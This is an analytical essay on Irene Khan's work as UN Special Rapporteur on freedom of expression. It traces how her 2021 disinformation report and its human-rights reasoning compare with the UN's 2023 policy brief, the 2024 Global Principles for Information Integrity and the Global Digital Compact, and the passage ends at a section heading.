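# Irene Khan's input to the UN Global Digital Compact and information integrity principles

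## Khan's office and her 2021 report on disinformation

Irene Khan, a Bangladeshi lawyer, served as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from 1 August 2020 to 31 July 2026. According to a UN press release carried by Scoop (2021), she was the first woman to hold the post since its creation in 1993 and had led Amnesty International from 2001 to 2009. In her first year in office, she wrote *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021), a report to the UN Human Rights Council on false information online and the responses of governments and social media companies. She found their responses inadequate and harmful to human rights, and she presented freedom of expression as the main means of fighting falsehood.

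The Human Rights Council, a body of UN member states, appoints Special Rapporteurs as independent experts, each to report on one subject or country. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, they are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for at most six years. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) gives them administrative support. The Samoa Ombudsman (2022) summarises their work as visiting countries that invite them, writing to states and others about alleged violations, publishing annual studies and offering advice. According to APC's *Civil Society Groups Welcome Irene Khan as the New Special Rapporteur*, a joint statement by thirteen organisations, the holders of Khan's post had sent thousands of letters to governments and made 39 country visits by 2020.

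None of this is binding, and BSS's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026), which covered Khan's final appearance before the Council, noted that rapporteurs do not speak for the UN. In April 2019, for example, her predecessor, David Kaye, wrote to Singapore's government to criticise a bill against online falsehoods. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's reply to the Special Rapporteur* (2019) rejected his objections one by one and ended with the reminder that "our laws are for us to make". The act came into force that October. A rapporteur can put a legal argument on record, but courts, campaigners and diplomats decide whether to use it.

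### Article 19 and the three-part test

Khan bases her argument on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties. The article protects freedom of opinion absolutely, so no government may punish people for holding a view or coerce them into one, even in an emergency. It also protects freedom of expression, which covers seeking, receiving and passing on information and ideas of every kind, through any medium. Governments may limit this second freedom, but only under strict conditions.

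Khan gave the absolute right to freedom of opinion an unusually large role. She argued that personalised recommendations and finely targeted messages can violate this right when they influence people's thinking without their knowledge or consent. Because the right is absolute, nothing can justify interfering with it. She acknowledged that people influence one another's opinions all the time, so she used knowledge and consent to distinguish influence from manipulation. It remains unclear how much consent a user gives by clicking through a platform's terms of service.

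Limits on expression must pass the three-part test from article 19(3) of the Covenant. The Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors the Covenant and is separate from the Human Rights Council, explained how to apply the test in its *General comment No. 34* (2011).

A limit on speech must be set by law. The Committee takes this to mean a public rule, precise enough for people to know in advance what they may say. The rule must also guide the officials who enforce it, and it cannot let them suppress whatever they choose.

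Under article 19, a government may limit expression only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

The limit must also be necessary and proportionate. The government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and it has to use the least intrusive measure that would work. In one of the Committee's examples, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the speakers of another, fails this test if the state could protect them without restricting speech. In another, a state moved a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community into a non-teaching job, and the Committee accepted the move because it protected children of that faith in the school district.

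A restriction that fails any one part is unlawful. The government bears the burden of proof for every part, and the Committee allows no "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives to national authorities.

### What counts as disinformation, and why falsity is not enough

Khan defined disinformation as false information that people spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, and misinformation as false information that they spread unknowingly. The European Commission had also counted misleading material and material spread for profit as disinformation, while the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed group on internet access, had disregarded intent.

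The distinction matters most when punishment is at stake. If a person invents a story about a minority group and a neighbour who believes it forwards it to friends, both spread the same words and do the same damage, but only the inventor meant to cause it. A criminal law based only on content would apply to both.

Khan admitted that nobody can draw clear lines between fact and falsehood, or between the presence and absence of harmful intent. She did not address a further problem with her definition, which, read strictly, covers only people who intend to cause social harm. She described disinformation as a lucrative business, but people who run a website that fabricates miracle cures for advertising revenue may not care whether they cause harm, and her definition would then exclude them.

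She was firmer on the law. Article 19 protects information whether or not it is true, so people may voice ill-founded opinions, joke, exaggerate and be wrong. Stopping falsehood is not one of the listed legitimate aims for restricting expression, so a government must name one that is, such as protecting public health, and show a close and concrete link between it and the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee had taken the same position in 2011, when it held that the Covenant permits no general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events.

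Khan did not object in principle to consumer protection and financial fraud laws, which deal with specific harms from false statements. She also did not rule out election laws against falsehoods that threaten the integrity of a vote, such as a false polling date, as long as the laws are narrow and temporary and do not restrict political debate. Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires governments to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, whether or not the statement is true.

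### State responses, and one "false news" law under the test

In the two years before the report, governments had shut down the internet around elections in Belarus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Myanmar, ostensibly to stop falsehoods that might incite violence. Khan considered any shutdown inherently disproportionate because it also blocks every other use of the network. She also doubted that shutdowns work, because people who cannot check a rumour are more likely to spread it. An Indonesian court had ruled against a shutdown in Papua and West Papua, finding it excessive and unnecessary.

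Her larger complaint was about criminal law. At least 17 states had passed laws against "problematic" pandemic information within a single year. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, told her that governments had jailed at least 34 journalists on "fake news" charges in 2020, compared with one in 2012. Many of the laws, she wrote, did not define falsehood or harm precisely, or require prosecutors to prove a link between the two. She also objected to laws in Kenya, Pakistan and Russia that let officials order platforms to delete posts or face heavy fines, with little or no court involvement. She added that some governments were spreading falsehoods themselves, and cited a Myanmar military "true news" team that posted doctored photographs during the Rohingya crisis.

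Khan cited several laws, including Malaysia's emergency ordinance of March 2021, which she said gave the executive unchecked discretion without judicial oversight. The government issued it while Parliament was suspended. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 applied the full test to the ordinance in *Malaysia* (2021). Malaysia has not ratified the Covenant, so the test does not bind it as a treaty obligation, but ARTICLE 19 argued that the Covenant largely reflects customary international law and should guide the interpretation of Malaysia's constitution.

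The ordinance is imprecise. It defined fake news as anything "wholly or partly false" about Covid-19 or the proclamation of emergency, as quoted in *Emergency ordinance on fake news in force from 12 March 2021* (2021), a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. If a nurse posts that her ward has 40 Covid patients when it has 38, her post is partly false. Whether she has committed an offence then depends on whether the post might cause "fear or alarm", which she cannot know when she writes it. The police could arrest her without a warrant.

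The government can justify the ordinance's aim only in part. Protecting public health is a permitted reason to restrict speech, and false medical claims in a pandemic can kill people. But the ordinance also covered statements about the emergency itself, and declaring the emergency was a political decision. ARTICLE 19 found that most of the offences had no discernible connection to public health, and that the drafters had copied large parts of the ordinance from a 2018 act that Parliament repealed before the pandemic began.

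The ordinance most clearly fails the test of necessity, and a better-drafted definition would not fix that. Fear and alarm are poor evidence of damage to health, since an accurate warning about a full hospital is also alarming. The Sarawak Tribune reported that offenders faced a fine of 100,000 ringgit, three years in prison or both. Officials could have published corrections and better data instead. Khan considered criminal penalties disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases. By June 2021 the police had opened at least 21 investigations under the ordinance, including one into a Facebook post that investigators thought could cause public anxiety about the government's measures against the virus.

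### Companies, and what Khan wanted instead

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect companies to respect rights, assess the effects of their products and offer redress when they do harm, although companies do not have the same legal duties as states. Khan thought the platforms' warning labels, fact-checking schemes and limits on message forwarding were generally positive but far from sufficient. These measures dealt with individual posts but did not address an advertising business that profits when sensational material holds people's attention.

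She had many specific complaints about social media companies. They scattered their rules across community standards, newsroom posts and help pages. Users apparently could not appeal when a platform labelled a post or made it less visible. Facebook published figures on the fake accounts it removed but none on how much content it had labelled as false. Voters in the United States got special election information centres that voters in most other countries did not. In Viet Nam, Facebook reportedly agreed in 2020 to censor more "anti-State" posts after the authorities had disrupted its servers for seven weeks.

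Her evidence on the business model is weaker than her legal analysis. She wrote that algorithms and targeted advertising are "largely credited" with pushing users towards extremist content, citing a submission from the telecoms company Vodafone. She also complained, with reason, that the platforms released no data on how many people saw or shared disinformation. Without such data, neither she nor the companies could determine how much the algorithms contribute.

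She recommended that governments publish official information without waiting for requests, protect journalists and a diverse media, and teach media and digital literacy in schools. She said data protection laws should restrict the tracking that targeted advertising depends on. Platform regulation should deal with transparency, due process for users and companies' checks on their own human rights impact, under a regulator independent of government. This regulator could penalise a platform for having no appeals procedure, but could not order it to delete a particular false post. Courts would still decide what is illegal. She saw promise in the European Union's draft Digital Services Act, which took a broadly similar approach, but warned that its value would depend on narrow drafting and truly independent regulators.

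Khan recommended that companies review their business models and assess the effects of their ranking systems, especially before and after elections. She wanted them to explain how their recommendations work, let users adjust them, and show targeted advertising only to people who opt in. She also asked for wider rights of appeal and suggested that outside "social media councils" hear some of the cases.

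### The objection from speed

Literacy lessons and a healthier press take years, while a false post can do harm within hours. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had made this point to Kaye two years earlier, in a letter arguing that a state needs the power to "break virality in a matter of hours" and that corrections seldom catch up with falsehoods unaided. Under Singapore's law, a minister acts first, usually by ordering a correction to appear while the original post stays up. An appeal can reach a court as early as nine days after someone challenges the order.

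Khan accepted that the speed of false information was central to public concern, but she thought quick suppression backfires. She called disinformation a consequence of social crisis and lost trust, and argued that censorship adds to the fear and mistrust that feed it. She also saw some value in faster measures that limit how far content spreads. Laws that restrict the amplification of illegal or harmful content could reduce its impact if they are precise and suppress only "undue reach". Platforms can also slow a rumour through their design, as WhatsApp did when it limited forwarding.

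The point about reach is stronger than the point about trust, because Khan wrote elsewhere in the same report that disinformation destroys trust in institutions. If mistrust and disinformation each worsen the other, addressing the mistrust does nothing about the falsehoods spreading today. She also did not consider correction orders separately from bans, although an order that leaves the post online is less intrusive than deletion or prison.

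Khan objected to who decides what is false under Singapore's law, and on what basis. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) defines a statement as false if it is "false or misleading", wholly or in part, which she quoted as a circular definition. The act also recognises preventing a loss of public confidence in the government as a public interest, an aim absent from the Covenant's list. A minister with those powers can act within hours, but may be judging a statement about the government's own conduct before any judge has looked at it.

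The UN Secretary-General issued the Global Principles for Information Integrity on 24 June 2024, and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, that September.

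## From the 2023 policy brief to the 2024 Global Principles for Information Integrity

The Global Principles began as a plan for a code of conduct. In *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global code to promote integrity in public information. According to Häkkinen and Saari's *The End of Infodemic?*, the General Assembly welcomed the idea in a resolution that December. Guterres then outlined the code in *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), a United Nations policy brief for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024. He launched the brief on 12 June 2023.

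### Policy brief 8 and its definitions

Guterres defined information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information" and named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as the threats to it. He acknowledged that these threats have no agreed definitions. For disinformation, he quoted Khan's definition, citing her 2021 report in a footnote, and one from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNESCO's definition covers false or misleading content that can cause specific harm, regardless of why people spread it.

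The two definitions conflict over intent, and Guterres sided with Khan. But his own working definition required an intention to deceive as well as an intention to harm, and it left out her condition that the harm be serious and social. His definition covers a restaurant owner's invented story about rats in a rival's kitchen, but Khan's probably does not, because a rival's lost customers are hardly a serious social harm. Guterres called disinformation "big business", but his definition, like Khan's, leaves out people who lie only for money.

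Guterres's definition of integrity is further from Khan's thinking. She held that falsity alone can never justify a restriction, and a government that promises to protect the accuracy of information could easily start treating inaccuracy as an offence. Guterres was aware of this danger. He set out the three-part test in the brief and wrote that states cannot add their own grounds for restriction. He noted that states had adopted or considered at least 70 laws on digital platforms in four years, some of them flawed and overbroad. He also warned that many states and politicians had used "alleged concerns over information integrity" as a pretext for attacking journalists and opponents.

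### What the code would have done

The proposed code had nine principles. Two were general commitments, to information integrity and to human rights. The others dealt with independent media, transparency, users' control over what they see, researchers' access to data, larger-scale responses, disincentives for spreading harmful content, and trust and safety. Guterres listed eighteen draft recommendations under these headings. He asked states not to use measures against falsehoods to block legitimate views, including through blanket internet shutdowns. He asked platforms to give researchers access to data and to "move away from" business models that put engagement above human rights.

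The United Nations described the code as voluntary and would invite member states to implement it. Guterres suggested that an independent observatory of experts could assess whether those who had signed up were following it.

One draft recommendation was that everyone, from governments to news outlets, should not use, support or amplify disinformation or hate speech "for any purpose". Taken literally, this applies to a newspaper that repeats a false claim to refute it.

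### The consultation, and why the code became principles

The UN's Department of Global Communications ran the consultation. Häkkinen and Saari, citing the Secretary-General's account, report that it took a year and involved governments, companies, media, academics and civil society. Anyone could also comment in writing. The UN's *Online Consultation Form for the UN Code of Conduct* allowed 200 words on each of the nine principles and had boxes for a new principle and for ideas on implementation. eTrade for all's *Code of Conduct* page gave the deadline as 1 December 2023, though the library federation IFLA's *UN Research on a Code of Conduct on Information Integrity* (2024) carries the date 4 January.

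Most of the known responses accepted the plan and tried to improve it. IFLA wanted more recognition for libraries. The Integrity Institute suggested ways to make the principles more specific. IT for Change's *Input to the Virtual Global Consultation* asked for a tenth principle on accountability and liability, with a binding international agreement to enforce it.

ARTICLE 19 (2024) questioned the plan for a code of conduct because such codes usually apply to companies in one industry that choose to join, whereas states already have binding treaty duties to protect the right to free expression. Inviting a government to respect that right suggests that it may decline. ARTICLE 19 instead proposed "guiding principles" or an "action plan" with detailed measures for meeting existing obligations and a clause stating that nothing in the document weakened them.

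The UN eventually published principles rather than a code. It explained that the consultations had shown a demand for "unifying recommendations" that would apply everywhere, but a code could have contained those too. The change is consistent with ARTICLE 19's advice, which may have contributed to it, although the UN did not say that it had.

### The Global Principles

The United Nations Global Principles define information integrity as "a pluralistic information space" that supports human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. The new wording focuses less on the accuracy of individual statements, which makes it harder for a government to present itself as the judge of truth. It is also vaguer, since a government could claim that almost any law promotes a peaceful society. Unlike the 2023 policy brief, the Global Principles do not define disinformation, misinformation or hate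 speech, so Khan's definition no longer appears.

Five principles replaced the nine:

- **Societal trust and resilience:** people's confidence in their sources of information, and society's ability to withstand manipulation.
- **Healthy incentives:** business models that do not reward harmful content.
- **Public empowerment:** users' control over what they see and how companies use their data.
- **Independent, free and pluralistic media:** safety for journalists and support for public interest news.
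- **Transparency and research:** access to the data that outsiders need to study platforms.

The UN made 22 recommendations to technology companies, more than to any other group. It asked them to assess the human rights risks of their products and publish the results, including before elections, and to commission regular outside audits. It also asked them to moderate content consistently in every language they operate in, hear appeals from users and non-users, and disclose governments' requests to remove or place content. Companies should also keep searchable libraries of advertisements showing who paid, how much and for which audience. For posts that break a platform's rules and undermine human rights, the UN suggested responses such as reducing amplification, adding labels and cutting off advertising income. It did not list deletion as an example, which fits Khan's interest in limiting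 reach.

The UN addressed a separate list of recommendations to "AI actors", meaning anyone involved in developing or running an AI system, including governments. They should train systems on reliable sources for issues critical to public well-being, and label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. They should also pay fairly for journalism and other protected work used in training, let outside researchers audit their models, and offer a legal "safe harbour" that protects researchers from lawsuits if they follow the rules on disclosing flaws. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* records that the UN's communications chief, Melissa Fleming, urged AI developers at the launch not to repeat the mistakes of social networks.

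Advertisers often cannot tell where their money goes, because automated systems place their advertisements on thousands of sites. The UN asked them to demand detailed records of where each advertisement appeared, and independent audits of the companies that sell the space. It also asked those companies to publish the criteria a website must meet to earn advertising income.

The UN asked states to keep the internet running, protect journalists and researchers, and obey human rights law when they restrict speech. It also asked them to publish official information promptly, teach media literacy and disclose the demands they make of technology companies.

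### The Principles beside Khan's 2021 recommendations

| Subject | Khan, 2021 | United Nations, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on restrictions | Only under articles 19(3) and 20(2) of the Covenant, read narrowly | Exceptional, set by law, necessary for a listed aim and proportionate | Matching |
| Internet shutdowns | None as a response to disinformation | None in any form, and no deliberate slowing | Matching |
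| Falsehoods from governments | No statements that officials know or should know to be false | No information operations that wilfully spread disinformation | Weaker |
| Criminal law | Only for the most egregious incitement; repeal of criminal libel | No recommendation | Absent |
| Forced removal of lawful posts | No orders to remove speech that international law protects | Disclosure of government requests, but no bar on such orders | Absent |
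| Regulators of platforms | Independence and limited powers, guaranteed by law | No recommendation | Absent |
| Media freedom | Free and diverse media, and safety for journalists | Free and plural media, and safety for journalists and fact-checkers | Matching |
| Company transparency | Figures on moderation and appeals, and on views and shares of disinformation | Figures on moderation, its resources and advertising, but not on views and shares | Weaker |
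| Data for researchers | Wider access that respects privacy | Wider access that respects privacy, at minimal cost and in usable formats | Matching |
| Advertising incentives | A review of business models, opt-in advertising and laws to limit tracking | A search for models without targeted advertising, and general privacy protections | Weaker |

The UN took a firmer position on internet shutdowns in the 2024 Principles than in the 2023 brief. In 2023, Guterres had criticised "blanket" shutdowns, which left room for a government to cut off one region or one service. The 2024 text covers these partial shutdowns too.

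The UN's standard for governments' own falsehoods is much easier to meet than Khan's. Khan's rule covers statements that officials should reasonably know are false, such as a wrong infection figure that a health minister repeats without checking. The UN's rule covers only information operations, so it does not apply to the minister.

The three missing items concern what happens to people who post something false. Khan derived her position on criminal penalties from the requirement of necessity, and a lawyer could do the same with the Principles. But a government with a law like Malaysia's 2021 ordinance could endorse the Principles and insist that its prison terms were necessary for public health, and nothing in the Principles would directly contradict it.

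The UN's request on advertising weakened between 2023 and 2024. In the policy brief, Guterres asked platforms to move away from harmful business models, but in the Global Principles the UN asked them to "scope" alternatives. Khan had also asked only for a review of those models, but she added calls for opt-in advertising and laws to limit tracking, which the Principles do not include.

Her argument that hidden manipulation can violate the absolute right to freedom of opinion is also missing. The UN mentions the right to hold opinions without interference but does not apply it to recommendation systems. Guterres came closest at the launch, when he said that "no one should be at the mercy of an algorithm they don't control" (Mishra, *Algorithms should not control what people see, UN chief says*). He was objecting to how companies track people and keep them hooked, and did not claim that this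 breached an absolute right.

### How much can be traced to Khan

The matching items are weak evidence of her influence, because most of them were already standard human rights law. ARTICLE 19 made a similar point about the draft code, finding that its core principles already appeared in UN resolutions, expert comments and special rapporteurs' recommendations. Khan's more distinctive ideas, such as opt-in advertising and the argument from freedom of opinion, do not appear in the final text.

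The footnotes to the 2023 brief are better evidence. Guterres cited Khan's 2021 report for the definition of disinformation and for the point that governments press platforms to do what they want. He also cited *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (Khan, 2022) on how weaponised information feeds hatred and prolongs wars, and a 2021 statement she made on women journalists.

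Guterres also wrote that state actors "should not make, sponsor, encourage or further false information", which is very close to one of Khan's recommendations but may not have come from her. He credited unnamed "freedom of expression experts" and cited his own 2022 report on disinformation. Khan's predecessor and three regional experts had used nearly the same words in a 2017 joint declaration, so Khan and Guterres could both have drawn on that.

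The Global Principles have no footnotes, and their list of seven resources includes the policy brief and Guterres's 2022 report but nothing by Khan. Her documented contribution is therefore to the brief, and any influence she had on the Principles was either indirect or left no public record.

Khan does not appear to have commented publicly on the brief, the code or the Principles, or to have discussed "information integrity" as a UN policy term, though she used similar language. In 2021 she wrote that the fundamental challenge was to restore trust in "the integrity of the information order". The United Nations' *UN / FREEDOM OF EXPRESSION* summarises later remarks in which she warned that censorship, attacks on the media and internet disruption erode public trust in the integrity of information, so on her account even censorship in the name of integrity would damage it.

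### The fear of censorship

C-Fam, a conservative advocacy group that follows the UN, argued in May 2023 that governments can easily politicise undefined terms such as "disinformation" and "hate speech" to silence opponents. This was a month before Guterres launched the brief, and C-Fam was reporting on a meeting about the Global Digital Compact, so it was objecting to the terms and not to the code itself. It claimed that Western countries call any criticism of gay and transgender advocacy hate speech, and that Islamic countries do the same with anti-Islamic views. It cited no laws to support these claims, but its main argument does not depend on the claims.

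ARTICLE 19, whose politics are very different, also feared that governments would restrict lawful speech and present this as a commitment to information integrity. It objected especially to the UN's working definition of hate speech, which covers any communication that attacks people or uses pejorative language about them because of who they are. A rude joke about a nationality would meet this definition, although the Covenant requires governments to prohibit only incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

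The UN answered that it had built the whole project on human rights. The United Nations (2024) press release for the launch quoted Guterres describing the Principles as "firmly rooted in human rights, including the rights to freedom of expression and opinion". A year earlier, Kivi (2023), a fact-checker at Logically Facts, had used the same kind of evidence to rate a claim that the code would increase censorship as false. Kivi was right that the brief does not call for censorship, but that does not settle how a government might use it. Kivi also found no evidence of severe concern among civil liberties groups, but ARTICLE 19 submitted its criticisms about six months later.

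Khan's reasoning supports the objection. She called disinformation an undefined concept that is "open to abuse", and described how Egypt had prosecuted journalists and human rights defenders for "false news" after they reported on the country's human rights record. She had also shown that governments borrow from texts that do not ban falsehoods, which weakens a reply the UN could make, that nobody can go to prison under a voluntary document. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove certain illegal posts quickly and did not penalise disinformation, yet other countries cited it when they proposed to have "fake news" removed without a court order.

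In 2021, Khan favoured defining the terms, calling it "vital to clarify the concepts" within human rights law. There is a case against doing so, because governments might copy a poor UN definition into their criminal codes. Unlike the more sceptical critics, Khan did not think vague terms were a reason for the UN to avoid the subject.

### Unclear scope, and rights as the purpose

ARTICLE 19 also complained that the draft code treated human rights as one principle among nine, when protecting them should have been the purpose of the whole document. Khan had taken a similar position, writing that freedom of opinion and expression is both "the objective and the means" of fighting disinformation. The UN partly addressed the criticism by placing a commitment to human rights at the core of all five principles, but it still presented information integrity as a way to achieve its development goals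 and protect its own operations.

The draft also addressed "all stakeholders" together, although a ministry, a newspaper and a private individual have different duties. The Principles give each group its own list and distinguish the legal obligations of states from the responsibilities of companies. They also drop the request not to amplify disinformation "for any purpose". Under the new wording, businesses and researchers should avoid "wilfully spreading or sponsoring" risks to information integrity, which is safer for anyone who repeats a lie to expose it. The UN's press release for the launch still listed the old request among the proposals.

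### A missed opportunity?

Bot Populi, an outlet of IT for Change, welcomed the broader definition of information integrity but called the Principles a missed opportunity. It objected that the UN had identified the platforms' business models as a major threat and then left the platforms to re-evaluate them. It wanted governments to require platforms to change their design so that divisive posts spread less easily. It also wanted public money and new revenue for local journalism, and pointed to Australia, where a law on bargaining between platforms and publishers raised more than 140 million US dollars for news outlets in its first year.

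The UN had conceded part of this in the Principles, writing that technology companies are "unlikely to readily abandon current business models". It hoped that better-informed advertisers would pressure them. It also reminded states of their duty to prevent abuses by businesses, including through legislation, but did not say what such laws should do about advertising or algorithms. A platform that ignores the request to look for other business models therefore risks only the loss of some advertisers under the Principles.

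Khan would agree that goodwill is not enough, since she wanted laws against pervasive tracking. She also shared some of Bot Populi's doubts about relying on user choice. Bot Populi argued that many people never change their default settings and that others would choose feeds that echo their own views. Khan had asked companies themselves to show users diverse viewpoints by default. But a law requiring platforms to promote certain kinds of lawful speech would go well beyond the procedural regulation she favoured.

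## The Global Digital Compact, 2023 to 2024

Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report that also called for a code of conduct on public information. He could issue the Global Principles on his own authority, but the Compact was an agreement between governments, which negotiated its wording through much of 2024. Khan called the negotiations an important opportunity, but no written submission from her is known. Her recorded part in the process consists of one paragraph in a report and a few remarks to diplomats in New York.

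### How governments wrote the Compact

The UN already had the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, civil society and technical experts discuss such questions. According to CEPA, an American foreign policy institute, Guterres thought the Forum could not keep up with artificial intelligence and growing rivalry between the great powers. He wanted governments to agree on common aims for the internet, data and AI.

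The UN took written contributions until the end of April 2023. Meanwhile, the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors to the UN, Anna Karin Eneström and Claver Gatete, led thematic meetings in New York. Eneström and Gatete (2023) invited governments to discuss "Human rights online" on 8 May and asked how to make digital platforms more accountable. Each delegate had three minutes to speak, and other participants could join remotely. The two announced briefers were Volker Türk (the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights) and Najat Maalla (the Secretary-General's representative on violence against children), and Khan was not on the list.

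That May, in the United Nations' policy brief 5, *A Global Digital Compact*, Guterres proposed "principles, objectives and actions" for a digital future based on universal human rights. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a summary of the early proposals, lists a promise by governments to avoid "blanket internet shutdowns", as well as common standards and industry codes of conduct for harmful content.

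Zambia then took Rwanda's place, and the two ambassadors circulated a first full text, the "zero draft", in April 2024. They revised it in May, June and July. They put the July revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. The deadline was 3 p.m. on 16 July, and governments objected. World leaders adopted a further revision on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Digital Watch (2024) describes the Pact's wider agenda as covering climate change, digital transformation and peace.

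### Khan's recorded part

*Sustainable development and freedom of expression* (Khan, 2023), published in the month the written consultation closed, covered much of the same material. Khan wrote that an estimated 2.7 billion people were offline, mainly because they could not afford access. Broadband cost 30 times more in the least developed countries than in developed ones. She criticised companies and governments for improving the connections of people who were already well connected, and recommended support for small networks that communities build and run themselves. She also asked governments to reaffirm the importance of free expression in the declaration of the September 2023 UN summit on the Sustainable Development Goals. Her recommendations do not mention the Compact.

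Khan (2023) mentioned the Global Digital Compact in her August report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*. In it, she examined "gendered disinformation", false or misleading material that people spread to silence women and gender nonconforming people and drive them out of public life. She cited a survey of 1,200 women journalists, 73 per cent of whom had experienced online violence in the course of their work. The survey measured online violence in general, and Khan acknowledged that research often fails to separate it from disinformation.

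Khan wanted global standards that civil society would help to write, because she saw weaknesses in the alternatives. She argued that criminal law cannot remove the prejudice that makes these campaigns effective, and called it a "blunt and dangerous instrument" in the hands of some states. She also did not want to leave the matter to the companies, whose advertising business she blamed for spreading divisive material. She named the Compact negotiations as a chance to agree on the standards.

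Khan presented the report on 12 October 2023 to the Third Committee, the General Assembly's committee on human rights. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 19th meeting* (2023), France asked how she would contribute to the negotiations, and Norway asked for advice on steering them. She replied that the Compact was "an interesting case in point", since national laws could not solve international problems. She recommended empowering women instead of merely protecting them, and involving civil society and companies. She also repeated that governments should regulate how platforms manage risks rather than regulate content.

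That answer contains general advice but no proposed wording, and the record mentions no submission. Summary records are condensed, so Khan may have gone further than this one shows. She also told the delegates that several governments, including the United Kingdom's, had sought her advice on legislation. She could have advised negotiators on the Compact in the same way, but there is no known public record of it.

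The meeting also showed how hard it would be to get Khan's main concept, gendered disinformation, into a text that needed broad agreement. Syria's delegate called it a "weird concept", and Egypt's categorically disagreed with the premise of the report. Khan spoke afterwards of a "single dissenting delegate", which understated the opposition. In the *Global Digital Compact*, governments promised to counter gender-based violence that technology enables or amplifies, but did not adopt her term.

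### What the special procedures and OHCHR contributed

A small Coordination Committee represents the special procedures experts, who numbered 87 at the end of 2024 and included Khan. The United Nations' *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) records that the Committee met the diplomats leading the Summit negotiations and took part in consultations in April 2024. The Committee asked governments to address human rights substantively and to make fuller use of the UN's human rights experts and bodies. Its advice concerned the Summit's outcome as a whole, and the record does not connect it to the Compact or to Khan personally.

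In the Pact, governments asked the Secretary-General to assess whether the human rights bodies needed more money and more predictable funding. The United Nations presents this as a response to Guterres's 2021 call. After the Summit, too late to affect either text, the experts adopted a joint declaration urging governments to build human rights into UN initiatives and to end the severe underfunding of the UN's human rights work.

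OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) was far more detailed. Its central request was for human rights to govern all the other topics in the Compact, because the UN had listed them as just one topic among several. The zero draft took that approach, and Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) praised it for treating human rights as a "cross-cutting principle". OHCHR may deserve some credit for this, although civil society groups also widely supported an approach based on human rights.

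Khan may have contributed indirectly to one sentence in the submission. OHCHR wrote that states must not disrupt the internet because doing so is "an inherently disproportionate restriction of access to information". Khan had used the identical sentence in her 2022 report on disinformation in armed conflict. But OHCHR credited it to a different UN document, from 2014, so either both took the words from an older text or OHCHR took them from Khan and gave the wrong reference.

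In its other references, OHCHR cited several reports by Khan's predecessor, David Kaye, including his proposal for social media councils, but none of Khan's. For disinformation it relied mainly on the Secretary-General's 2022 report, although Khan had published two reports on the subject by then. This makes it hard to present the submission as a way of advancing her ideas.

OHCHR also asked for several bans and pauses that the final Compact does not contain. It wanted governments to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and to suspend the use of remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces until authorities could show it was accurate and did not discriminate. It proposed a similar pause on sales of surveillance systems.

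### The adopted text beside Khan's positions

Governments based the Compact on international law, including human rights law. They promised to protect all human rights in the digital space and to avoid restrictions on the flow of information that break international law. Khan would have wanted the Compact to spell out the three-part test, because governments that restrict speech usually claim to be acting lawfully. If a ministry blocks a satirical website and cites public order, the Compact gives the site's owner no standard for challenging that claim. The owner must rely on the Covenant, which the Compact does not change.

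The Compact's commitment to "refrain from Internet shutdowns" also covers measures that target internet access. This is broader than the early proposals, which referred to "blanket" shutdowns, and the UN had made the same change in the Global Principles. It is also close to Khan's April 2023 report, in which she opposed slowdowns and disruptions to mobile connections as well as complete shutdowns. But she had already asked governments to stop because shutdowns violate existing rights. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights and against shutdowns, complained during the drafting that this part of the text did not refer to human rights and set no consequences for governments that ignored it. It also noted that shutdowns received less attention in later drafts.

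In the Compact, governments asked technology companies to apply the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, assess the effects of their products and provide a remedy for abuses. They also wanted platforms to explain their moderation and recommendation systems and give researchers access to data. These requests match Khan's preference for regulating procedures, which she called "smart" regulation in 2023. But the Compact, like the Global Principles, omits her call for opt-in advertising. She had warned that efforts against gendered disinformation were unlikely to work unless they dealt with the platforms' business model.

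The Compact also only asks companies to meet their responsibilities. An interviewee told CIVICUS Lens, a publication of the civil society alliance CIVICUS, that the text could have been stronger on accountability, particularly for large technology companies. Khan had asked for laws making due diligence compulsory. Governments can pass such laws without contradicting the Compact, but they have not promised to.

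In the Compact, governments adopted the Secretariat's phrase "information integrity" and promised to support independent media, teach people to judge information and publish reliable facts, all of which Khan had recommended. Like the Global Principles, the Compact does not define disinformation. It also omits her rule against false statements by officials, so it deals with falsehood mainly as something spread by people other than officials.

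In the Compact, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and to hold a global dialogue on how to govern it. They also asked companies to label AI-generated material. These commitments cannot have come from Khan's main proposals on AI, which she made after the Compact was complete. A more likely source is the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which recommended both a panel and a dialogue.

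### War and the "non-military domain"

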